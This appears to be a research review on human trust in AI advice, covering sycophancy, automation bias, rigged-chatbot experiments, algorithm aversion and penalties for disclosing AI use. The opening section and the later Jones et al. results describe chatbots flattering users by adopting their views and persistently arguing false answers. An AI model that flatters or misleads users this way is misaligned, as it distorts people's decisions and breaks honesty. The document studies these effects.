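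In the earlier example, the patient is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, the chatbot is right on 90%, and their independent agreement justified 95% confidence. Now suppose she tells the chatbot her view first, and it flatters her by switching to her answer in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. It will agree with her on 83 of 100 questions, and she will be right on only 66 or 67 of those. Its agreement now justifies about 80% confidence, so if she doesn't know about the flattery, she has a credibility excess of about 15 points. Its disagreement is as informative as before, because it is still right in 79% of the cases where it contradicts her.

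Training may encourage models to agree with users. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that developers train models towards responses that human raters reward, and that raters demonstrably prefer responses that agree with them. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) also cites earlier findings that AI systems are more likely to accept misinformation when a question presupposes it. Someone who asks why ginger works better than chemotherapy, and so most needs correcting, is therefore at more risk of being misled than someone who asks whether it does.

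In a 2025 experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right than people who used a less flattering one. They also rated its responses as better and trusted it more. This is direct evidence that flattery makes a chatbot seem more credible. It doesn't show how large the credibility excess is, because personal conflicts seldom have a right answer that researchers can check.

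An answer can also seem reliable because it happens to match what someone already thinks. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers about it. The researchers had picked the wrong answers that appeared most often in search results. Participants who knew a little about a topic may well have seen the same mistake before and taken the chatbot's answer as confirmation.

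### Borrowed authority

People who cite a source risk being caught if they misquote it, since anyone can look it up. Their citation is therefore a fair sign that they have read the source. But a model can produce a citation whether or not the source supports the claim.

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a study in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. A reader who trusts the BBC may give the same credibility to a claim that appears beside its name, but if the attribution is wrong, the BBC's record is no evidence for the claim. The study shows that a source's name can be a poor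 cue to reliability, though it didn't measure how strongly readers respond to that cue.

Readers could protect themselves by following the links, but Yazan and colleagues found that they rarely do. The chatbot in their experiment had instructions to link to its sources, and the researchers made sure that the links in its prepared answers worked, whether the answers were right or wrong. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. Many participants searched for themselves instead, which is a reasonable way to check an answer but doesn't show whether the cited page supports it.

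A chatbot merges its sources into a single text, which makes it harder to notice when some of them are unreliable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues contrast chatbots with older search engines, which gave people a list of documents and left them to judge each one. A reader of a chatbot's answer can't easily see that one sentence came from a medical journal and the next from a shop selling supplements, and the journal's name may lend credibility to both.

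The name of an organisation or profession can also make an answer seem more reliable. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, people trusted the model's accurate answers more when the researchers said a doctor had written them. A hospital's logo above a chatbot might well have the same effect. The logo would be good evidence of the chatbot's reliability if the hospital had tested the chatbot on the questions its patients ask, but not if it had only bought a licence.

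### Success in another field

Success at one task or a good exam result is weaker evidence of wider competence in a model than in a person. Someone who sees a model solve a hard mathematics problem may therefore be too confident that it can solve an easier one. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered two or three in ten trials, although it could write fluently about almost anything, partly because models process text as tokens rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, went through the word letter by letter and correctly answered one.

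A model's strength in one area of knowledge also only imperfectly predicts its strength in another. An earlier 2026 edition of the Artificial Analysis benchmark covered six fields, including health, law and software engineering, and three companies each had a model that led in at least one. The firm advised choosing a model for its intended use rather than its general performance. The late 2026 results for Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini models show that even within a single benchmark, the model with the most right answers was not the one that best avoided wrong ones.

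A model's success on benchmarks is some evidence that its other answers are reliable, since a model that does well on many tests will probably do better on the next one than a model that does badly on all of them. Credibility becomes excessive when people treat this success as strong evidence about a question unlike the ones in the tests. People plausibly do this, but benchmark results can't show how often.

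There is some evidence that people rely heavily on their impressions of what a chatbot can handle. Yazan and colleagues asked participants to rate how difficult each question was for the chatbot, and these ratings predicted whether participants agreed with its answer more strongly than whether the answer was correct. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, which helped them when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them when it was right. The researchers had chosen at random which answers would be wrong, so a question's difficulty did not indicate whether the chatbot had answered it correctly. However, participants gave these ratings after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

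## What people do with wrong AI advice

Suppose the patient has correctly concluded that her antibiotic is safe to take with her blood pressure tablet, but then her chatbot tells her it isn't. She can drop her view, keep it, or go and check. Researchers have run many experiments on this choice, usually by giving people AI advice that the researchers know to be wrong.

### Answer, advice, answer again

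Most of these experiments use the judge-advisor system, a design from the psychology of advice. A participant (the "judge") answers a question, receives advice, and then answers again. The difference between the two answers shows the effect of the advice. Raees and Papangelis found this kind of procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

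(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the patient guesses that a course of antibiotics lasts 10 days, the chatbot's answer is 7, and she settles on 9, she has moved one of the three days toward the chatbot's answer, so the weight is 1/3. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it. It doesn't measure whether the advice should have changed her estimate.

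For questions with a right answer, two rates are more useful. One is what researchers call relative AI reliance, which is how often she switched to the right answer when she was first wrong and the chatbot was right. The other is relative self-reliance, which is how often she kept her answer when she was first right and the chatbot was wrong.

In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the patient is right on 70 and the chatbot on 90. Only the chatbot is right on 27 of them, and only the patient on 7. If she always follows the chatbot, her rate of switching to correct advice is 100% and her rate of keeping a correct answer is 0%. If she instead switches on 24 of the 27 and keeps her answer on 3 of the 7, her rates are 89% and 43%. She looks much more discerning but still gets 90 questions right. A study that reported only final accuracy would not show the difference between these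 two ways of using the chatbot.

An older scoring method counts every wrong answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, including her answers to the 3 questions that she and the chatbot both got wrong from the start. The advice didn't change those answers, so counting them can make it look more harmful than it was.

A weakness of the two-step design is that it makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Someone who asks a chatbot at home may not have formed a view, and may have less to defend. Some experiments therefore skip the first answer and compare people who have access to AI with people who don't.

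### Automation bias

Psychologists studied this problem well before chatbots existed, mostly in aviation. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues gave the name "automation bias" to two kinds of mistake. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because an automated aid did not report it. A commission error happens when someone follows an aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

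*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch a map and a set of gauges, and press the right button whenever an event occurred. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid missed 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always accurate.

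Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though an instrument they knew to be perfect contradicted it on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

When the researchers asked them afterwards, participants underrated the aid. On average they thought it was about 81% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable. Their stated opinion showed a credibility deficit of 13 percentage points, even though they had clearly relied on the aid too much. A busy person may follow a source because doing so is easy, whatever she would say about its reliability.

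Students who used the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped them more on ordinary events than it hurt them when it failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which covered the study by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits. The warning seems fair for cases where automation fails, but the students' overall scores don't suggest that pilots would be safer without it.

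Professional pilots made such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that would have confirmed the automation's report but weren't there. If chatbot users do the same, asking them afterwards whether they checked an answer may be unreliable.

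### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The students in the flight simulator had accurate gauges in front of them, but people who ask a chatbot a question often have nothing comparable. They can still decline to answer when they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do so when AI is available.

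In five experiments, 3,132 people received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little text online covers such details, and the language model used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered the questions wrong. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know.

In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about one request in ten, so for Study 1b the researchers showed participants wrong answers it had given earlier. In that study, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

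Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and paid some participants for accuracy. These participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Study 2 | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI, no payment | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 38 |
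| AI, payment | 2% | 17% | 74 |

Without AI or payment, participants' average confidence was close to the share of questions they got right, so as a group they had a fair idea of how little they knew. With AI, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 66 percentage points. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the drop in accuracy from 28% to 10% means that many people with AI gave up answers they knew or would have guessed correctly.

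Under the payment rule, participants could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants without AI lost about 1.3 cents per question on average, and those with AI lost about 6.4 cents. Both groups would have earned more by writing "I don't know" for all six questions.

Payment did change how people used the model. Paid participants consulted it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid ones, and got more answers right. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, payment also raised the share of questions that people with AI declined, from 2% to 8%. But the share rose from 32% to 41% among people without AI, so the gap between the groups stayed about as wide.

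In Study 4, the model's answer appeared automatically, like an AI summary above search results. Unpaid participants declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without the AI. So people say "I don't know" less often even when they haven't chosen to ask the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with older research on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. The contrast is less striking than it sounds, because people with their own estimate have a reason to keep part of it, while someone who has no idea what colour a cartoon turtle is has nothing to average with the advice.

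### A chatbot that is secretly wrong half the time

Film details are hard to work out by thinking, but most people can solve the puzzles used in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) with a little effort. The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

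In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven such puzzles. About two-thirds of them could choose to consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

Participants used the chat on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with AI solved 71% when the model was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer incorrectly. Those with AI were also more confident overall (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the seven answers were wrong.

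The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32%, about 14 percentage points, measures the harm better than the 80% figure does. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so many participants who followed the model's wrong answer would probably have made a mistake without it. The 14-point average includes puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. If the model had no effect on those, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did open it.

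Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data measure how often people adopted wrong answers, but not how much scrutiny each person applied. They classified participants as surrendering whether they had read the explanation carefully and found it convincing or had copied the answer without reading the explanation.

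*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, which studies often conflate. Someone can suspect an answer and use it anyway, or check it and fail to find the mistake. Nearly every study the paper reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured scepticism or checking.

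Some indirect evidence suggests that scrutiny matters. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, and those who said they trusted AI more followed more of them. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate both with and without AI. Combining all three experiments, Shaw and Nave estimated that time pressure made people more likely to follow a wrong answer than to override it correctly.

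In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the model's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just warier. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy considerably. They solved 46% of the puzzles on which the model was set to be wrong, compared with 64% of those they faced without AI.

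### Learning whom to follow

The same participants received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback, while Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback without payment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and stated their confidence in each answer. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those five again. The instructions warned that the adviser might sometimes be wrong. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer.

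The adviser built a track record over the first four discussions. A helpful adviser was right in all four, a mixed one in two, and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth discussion, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it changed the participant's answer.

| Experiment and final question | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
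| 1: feedback, on a question participants were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, on a question participants were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, on a question participants had confidently right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, on a question participants had confidently right | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people followed advisers with good records much more than advisers with bad ones. Without it, the record made no detectable difference, and an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four still talked 48% of people out of a correct answer that they had been about 95% sure of. (The difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance.)

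In the third experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the final question, even if it had been helpful until then. The 67% figure therefore shows that a good record made people easier to mislead, not that they benefited from good advice.

It was probably reasonable for participants to be misled. Laplace's rule of succession, a Bayesian rule for someone who starts with no opinion of a source, gives a source that has been right *s* times out of *n* a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being right next time. The adviser had been right on all four earlier questions, which gives 83%. By design, participants' own confident answers had been right on only two of the same four, which gives 50%. A participant who had just learned this had good reason to prefer the adviser's answer to her own.

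The rule gives an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four only a 17% chance of being right next time. With two options, the sensible response is to choose the one it doesn't recommend. In the first experiment, 61% of people who had seen the adviser fail four times still adopted its answer. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants were so unsure of their first answers. The group had only 37 people, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result suggests that people without a firm view of their own can keep following a source after clear evidence against it.

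### Why participants didn't learn without feedback

The design gave people without feedback little evidence of whether their adviser was helpful, so they were not necessarily gullible. Each participant had been confidently right on two of the four early questions and confidently wrong on the other two. A helpful adviser agreed with the two right answers and disputed the two wrong ones, while an unhelpful adviser did the reverse. Both kinds therefore agreed with the participant twice and disagreed with her twice, so she could work out which kind she had only from the quality of its arguments.

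The model's arguments did help people at the time. In early disagreements in the third experiment without feedback, the model persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet people who had resisted its false claims were no warier of it on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

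People can sometimes learn about an adviser without feedback, as they did in earlier studies that Jones and colleagues cite. In one of these, participants estimated the dates of historical events. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously wrong, but a wrong answer to a two-option question is harder to notice, and a model can support it with a plausible argument. In the third experiment, conversations changed 42% of final answers, while a message stating only the answer changed 17%.

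### Human advisers and AI advisers

In the fourth experiment, some people discussed the questions with GPT-5 and others with another participant, and everyone got feedback. Across all the discussions, people ended up with the answer GPT-5 recommended 83% of the time and the answer the other participant recommended 65% of the time. In first discussions where the adviser disagreed with them, the figures were 83% and 50%.

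The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them, often one they had just rejected. The model's messages were about four times as long as theirs, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. These results therefore don't show that people prefer machines to human experts.

Participants didn't know in advance whether they were talking to a person or a model. Nearly everyone who talked to the model guessed it was an AI. About half of those who talked to a person also guessed they were talking to an AI, and they were no easier to persuade than the rest of that group. The model's advantage therefore probably came more from how it argued than from people's opinion of AI.

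People in the experiment also had high trust in the model from the start, before it had a record of good advice. Feedback mainly made them rely on it less when it turned out to be wrong. On the final questions, people followed a helpful model 90% of the time and a mixed one 55% of the time. They followed helpful human advisers 51% of the time and mixed ones 45% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

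### Is it a mistake to follow rigged advice?

All three research teams decided when the AI would be wrong, and someone who normally gets good answers from a chatbot had little reason to expect errors. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to newer models, including GPT-5.5, all the models failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. A participant who was 76% confident in an unnamed AI's answer may have given it roughly the credibility that AI answers had deserved elsewhere. If so, she overrated this model's reliability on these questions, but her confidence didn't exceed what her evidence supported.

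Shaw and Nave's first experiment suggests that people were right to use the chat. The model was set to be wrong about half the time, but people with access to it still solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people without it. If participants had used the chat the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would have helped them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy.

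This objection is valid for several of the most striking results. The drops in accuracy, the inflated confidence, and the rates at which people followed wrong answers show that the researchers managed to deceive their participants. They don't show how often people accept wrong answers in everyday life, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Nor do they show that people would do better by following AI less.

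It doesn't explain everything, though. If unpaid participants in the film experiments had been using the AI as well as they could, a ten-cent payment shouldn't have made them consult it less and get more answers right. Some of them may have been following the AI because it was easy, which seems at least as likely as the payment having made them suspect a trick. The flight simulator experiment is also hard to explain this way. The researchers told students that the aid could fail, it failed only occasionally, and the students could see the correct reading on the screen. But they were also busy with another task, and looking at the gauges took attention away from it.

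The objection doesn't undermine the claim that people say "I don't know" less often when they have AI advice. Participants in the film experiments got no feedback, so they couldn't have been reacting to the AI's errors unless an answer looked implausible. An AI that was usually right should therefore make people just as unwilling to say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested this yet. If it is true, whether the change is bad for the user depends on how reliable her AI is.

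It is more clearly a problem for people who rely on her. Someone who would once have heard her say "I don't know" and asked a pharmacist now gets a confident answer.

The finding that participants didn't learn without feedback also holds, because it doesn't depend on whether they were being reasonable. Even a careful person can't correct her opinion of a source if nothing she sees distinguishes a good source from a bad one. But the experiment covered only five short conversations, and a regular user has months to notice mistakes.

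There is less evidence about advice that nobody has manipulated. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to work through ten medical scenarios. Participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did on their own, and no more often than people using their usual resources. Since the models did better alone, at least part of the problem lay in how people and models interacted. Some users may have failed to get good advice from the model, or failed to use it when they did.

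### Why ordinary use may not correct an excess

People can learn from experience that they trust a chatbot too much only if they find out that particular answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear and usually have several possible causes. A patient who follows a chatbot's diet and feels no better after six months can't easily tell whether the advice was wrong. Some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

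Feedback can also be one-sided. If the chatbot wrongly tells the patient that two medicines are safe together, she may become ill and discover the error. If it wrongly tells her that the combination is dangerous, she avoids it, nothing happens, and the warning seems to have worked. Over time she could learn to distrust its reassurances while continuing to overrate its warnings.

A user can check a chatbot's answers herself, but this takes time, and the more accurate the chatbot is, the fewer mistakes she finds. If each check takes ten minutes and the chatbot is right 90% of the time, she spends an average of 100 minutes for every mistake she finds. If it is right 99% of the time, she spends nearly 17 hours. It is sensible to check a good source less often, but someone who rarely checks is slow to learn which kinds of questions it often gets wrong.

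She can't safely check only the answers that seem suspicious, because, as Blanchard and colleagues note, correct and invented answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Her own knowledge gives her some protection, but mostly on questions where she is already confident and has less need of it. Combining their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth if people were 90% confident in their first answer, but only about one point more persuasive if they were 50% confident. Confidence wasn't a very good guide to accuracy either, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

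A user who has learned how a chatbot behaves may have to start again when the company changes the model. Jones and colleagues had to use GPT-5 for their final experiment because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 had flattered people in 40% of conversations, compared with 8% for GPT-5. When the researchers told the models to argue for a false answer, GPT-4.5 sometimes admitted that the answer was wrong, but GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. A user who had learned from GPT-4.5 that a chatbot tends to abandon false claims when challenged would have wrongly taken GPT-5's persistence as a sign that its claim was true.

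A drop in accuracy can be just as hard to notice. In the earlier example, an unannounced update lowered the chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85%. If the patient checks 20 answers after the update, she should expect to find three mistakes instead of one. But she still has about an 18% chance of finding one or none and concluding that the chatbot is as good as ever.

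## When AI output, or a person who used AI, is believed too little

A user who catches her chatbot making a mistake can overreact. For example, a patient who finds one wrong dose and goes back to guessing gives up a source that is right more often than she is. Before today's chatbots, psychologists documented this reaction in people who used simple statistical models and named it algorithm aversion.

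### Abandoning a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used details such as test scores and interview ratings to predict how real applicants had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases and saw the model's results, their own, or both. The rest had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus on ten new cases.

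People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop using a GPS that picks a slow route, though he would usually forgive himself for picking the same one.

Some loss of confidence is reasonable. Suppose a participant expects the model to be right 90% of the time and herself 60%, and practice shows that the model is right only 70% of the time. She should correct her excess of 20 percentage points but still bet on the model. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* suggests that people lose more confidence than is reasonable because they often expect machines to be perfect, so they take any error as a sign that the whole system is inadequate.

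### The same advice with two labels

In these experiments, participants who hadn't seen any results chose the model more often than the human, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. Even so, other researchers often cite the experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and one pound off the person's actual weight. The researchers told some people that the advice was an average of earlier guesses, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier guesses. People moved 30% of the way towards the advice when it seemed to come from other people and 45% when it seemed to come from an algorithm. The researchers call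 this preference algorithm appreciation, and found it again for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction.

Even moving 45% of the way towards the advice was too little. People should generally move about halfway towards advice from one random stranger, and this advice combined the guesses of 415 strangers. People can therefore prefer an algorithm to other advisers and still underuse it, because they give too much weight to their own first guess.

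The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Aversion therefore seems most likely when people have seen the algorithm fail, or when using it means setting aside their own judgement. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

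How much people trust an algorithm also depends on the subject. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's. That preference may be reasonable, since their friends know what they like.

*In Praise of Computation* reports that people divided about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it, but many others didn't.

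### Aversion and appreciation with newer AI

Both patterns appear with language models. In the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed GPT-5 more than they followed other participants, but a mixed record reduced GPT-5's influence far more than it reduced a human adviser's. That drop was hardly a credibility deficit, because the adviser with the mixed record had been wrong half the time. If anything, people reacted too little to the humans' records.

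Hesitation about AI advice isn't always a credibility deficit either. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes two experiments in which people took longer to judge advice from an AI than advice from a human. In one, they also agreed with the AI less on difficult cases. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. People seemed to require more evidence before either agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. This extra care may help them judge the advice better.

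Language models may themselves underrate AI sources. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked models to rate their trust in a human and in an algorithm, and every model rated the human higher. They rated an "LLM agent" even lower than a plain algorithm. A model whose behaviour matched these ratings could pass the bias on to users when it weighs sources for them.

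### When accurate models don't help

A good source can fail to help someone who doesn't distrust it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the trial of ten medical scenarios that Blanchard and colleagues described. Doctors wrote the scenarios, one of which was about a student with a sudden, severe headache. The 1,298 UK participants said which conditions they suspected and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

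The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario by itself | 95% |
| The model talks with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| The participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used chatbots. The models alone chose the right course of action 56% of the time, but people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

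Disbelief can't explain the first drop in the table, because nobody can disbelieve an answer that never appears. That drop makes up about 26 of the roughly 60 percentage points lost. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

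Disbelief could explain the second drop, since these participants had seen a relevant condition and left it out, but they may also have been unable to tell which conditions were relevant. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and participants listed 1.3. Someone who picked 1.3 out of 2.2 at random would keep any given condition about 60% of the time, which would reduce the average of 69% to about 41%. This is a rough estimate, partly because people could list their own ideas, but it suggests that trouble choosing could account for most of the second drop. Participants chose only a little better than at random, since 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 39% of those participants listed.

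Those figures also mean that a participant who doubted a given suggestion was usually right to do so. She needed a way to tell the good suggestions from the rest.

When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Much was therefore lost in conversation even without human participants, though more was lost with them. Poor communication probably explains more of the gap than disbelief does, but the trial didn't measure how much participants believed each suggestion. It also used models from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better test scores will mean better results for users.

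Surveys of ordinary use leave the same uncertainty. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, about half of the 63 chatbot users followed the health advice they got and 12 cross-checked it, so at least 21 did neither. Some of them may have dismissed good advice, and others may have had no reason to act on it.

### Headlines with an AI label

Labeling a text as AI-generated can lower belief in it, regardless of its content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested this in two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK. In the first, participants saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. People had written half of the headlines and ChatGPT the rest.

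Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones on a six-point scale. Labelling them as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, nearly cancelling that advantage. The label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, and on human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. The effect was small, with the AI label lowering ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the label "False".

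When the label came with no explanation, readers seem to have assumed that AI had done everything. In the second experiment, the label had no detectable effect when the researchers explained that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no explanation.

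Whether readers should believe a headline less because it has an AI label depends on how reliable labelled headlines are compared with ordinary ones. Suppose 90% of the ordinary headlines in a reader's feed are accurate, but only 80% of those with an AI label are. Unless she knows more about a particular labelled headline, she should be 10 percentage points less confident in it than in an ordinary one. If both kinds are accurate 90% of the time, believing a headline less because of its label is a credibility deficit.

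In the experiment, a headline's authorship was unrelated to whether it was true, so the discount was a credibility deficit by the reliability standard. But participants couldn't have known this, and they may have seen plenty of careless AI content elsewhere. By Fricker's standard, some of them may have judged the headlines correctly on the evidence they had.

A reader can also discount for AI use twice. Suppose she knows that a newspaper's articles are right 95% of the time, and that figure already includes articles drafted with AI. She shouldn't trust an article less because it is labeled as AI-drafted, unless she has evidence that the paper's AI-drafted articles are worse than its others.

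### People who say they used AI

People can also be trusted less when they disclose that they used AI in their work. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this effect in *The transparency dilemma*. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell in all 13 of their experiments, which involved more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that she had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves.

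Doubts about AI's accuracy explain only part of this penalty, which was smaller but still present among people who considered AI accurate. Mirjam Sophia Glessmer (2025), in a blog post about the study, adds that people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than they trusted an AI doing the same task on its own. If they had been worried only about the AI's mistakes, adding a person shouldn't have lowered their trust.

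In a second paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann trace the loss of trust to three impressions of the person who used AI. She seems not to be doing the job the normal way, to be less committed to it, and to be offering something other than her own judgement. People raised these concerns in written interviews, and a later experiment linked all three to lower trust.

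These impressions only partly concern whether what she says is true. Schilke and Reimann define trust as willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another person, and a student might resent a professor's grading while still believing her lectures. Other experiments come closer to measuring belief. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 people public health messages. Disclosing at the start that AI had generated a message made it less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information, but the disclosure protected the credibility of the institution that sent the message. In a study of 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found an "AI penalty" both for messages written entirely by AI and for messages a person had written with its help.

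Explaining that AI had played a minor part removed the penalty for headlines, but not for people who disclosed using AI. Ober reports that trust still fell when someone said that she had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. This is perhaps because readers judge a headline mostly by its accuracy but a colleague partly by her effort.

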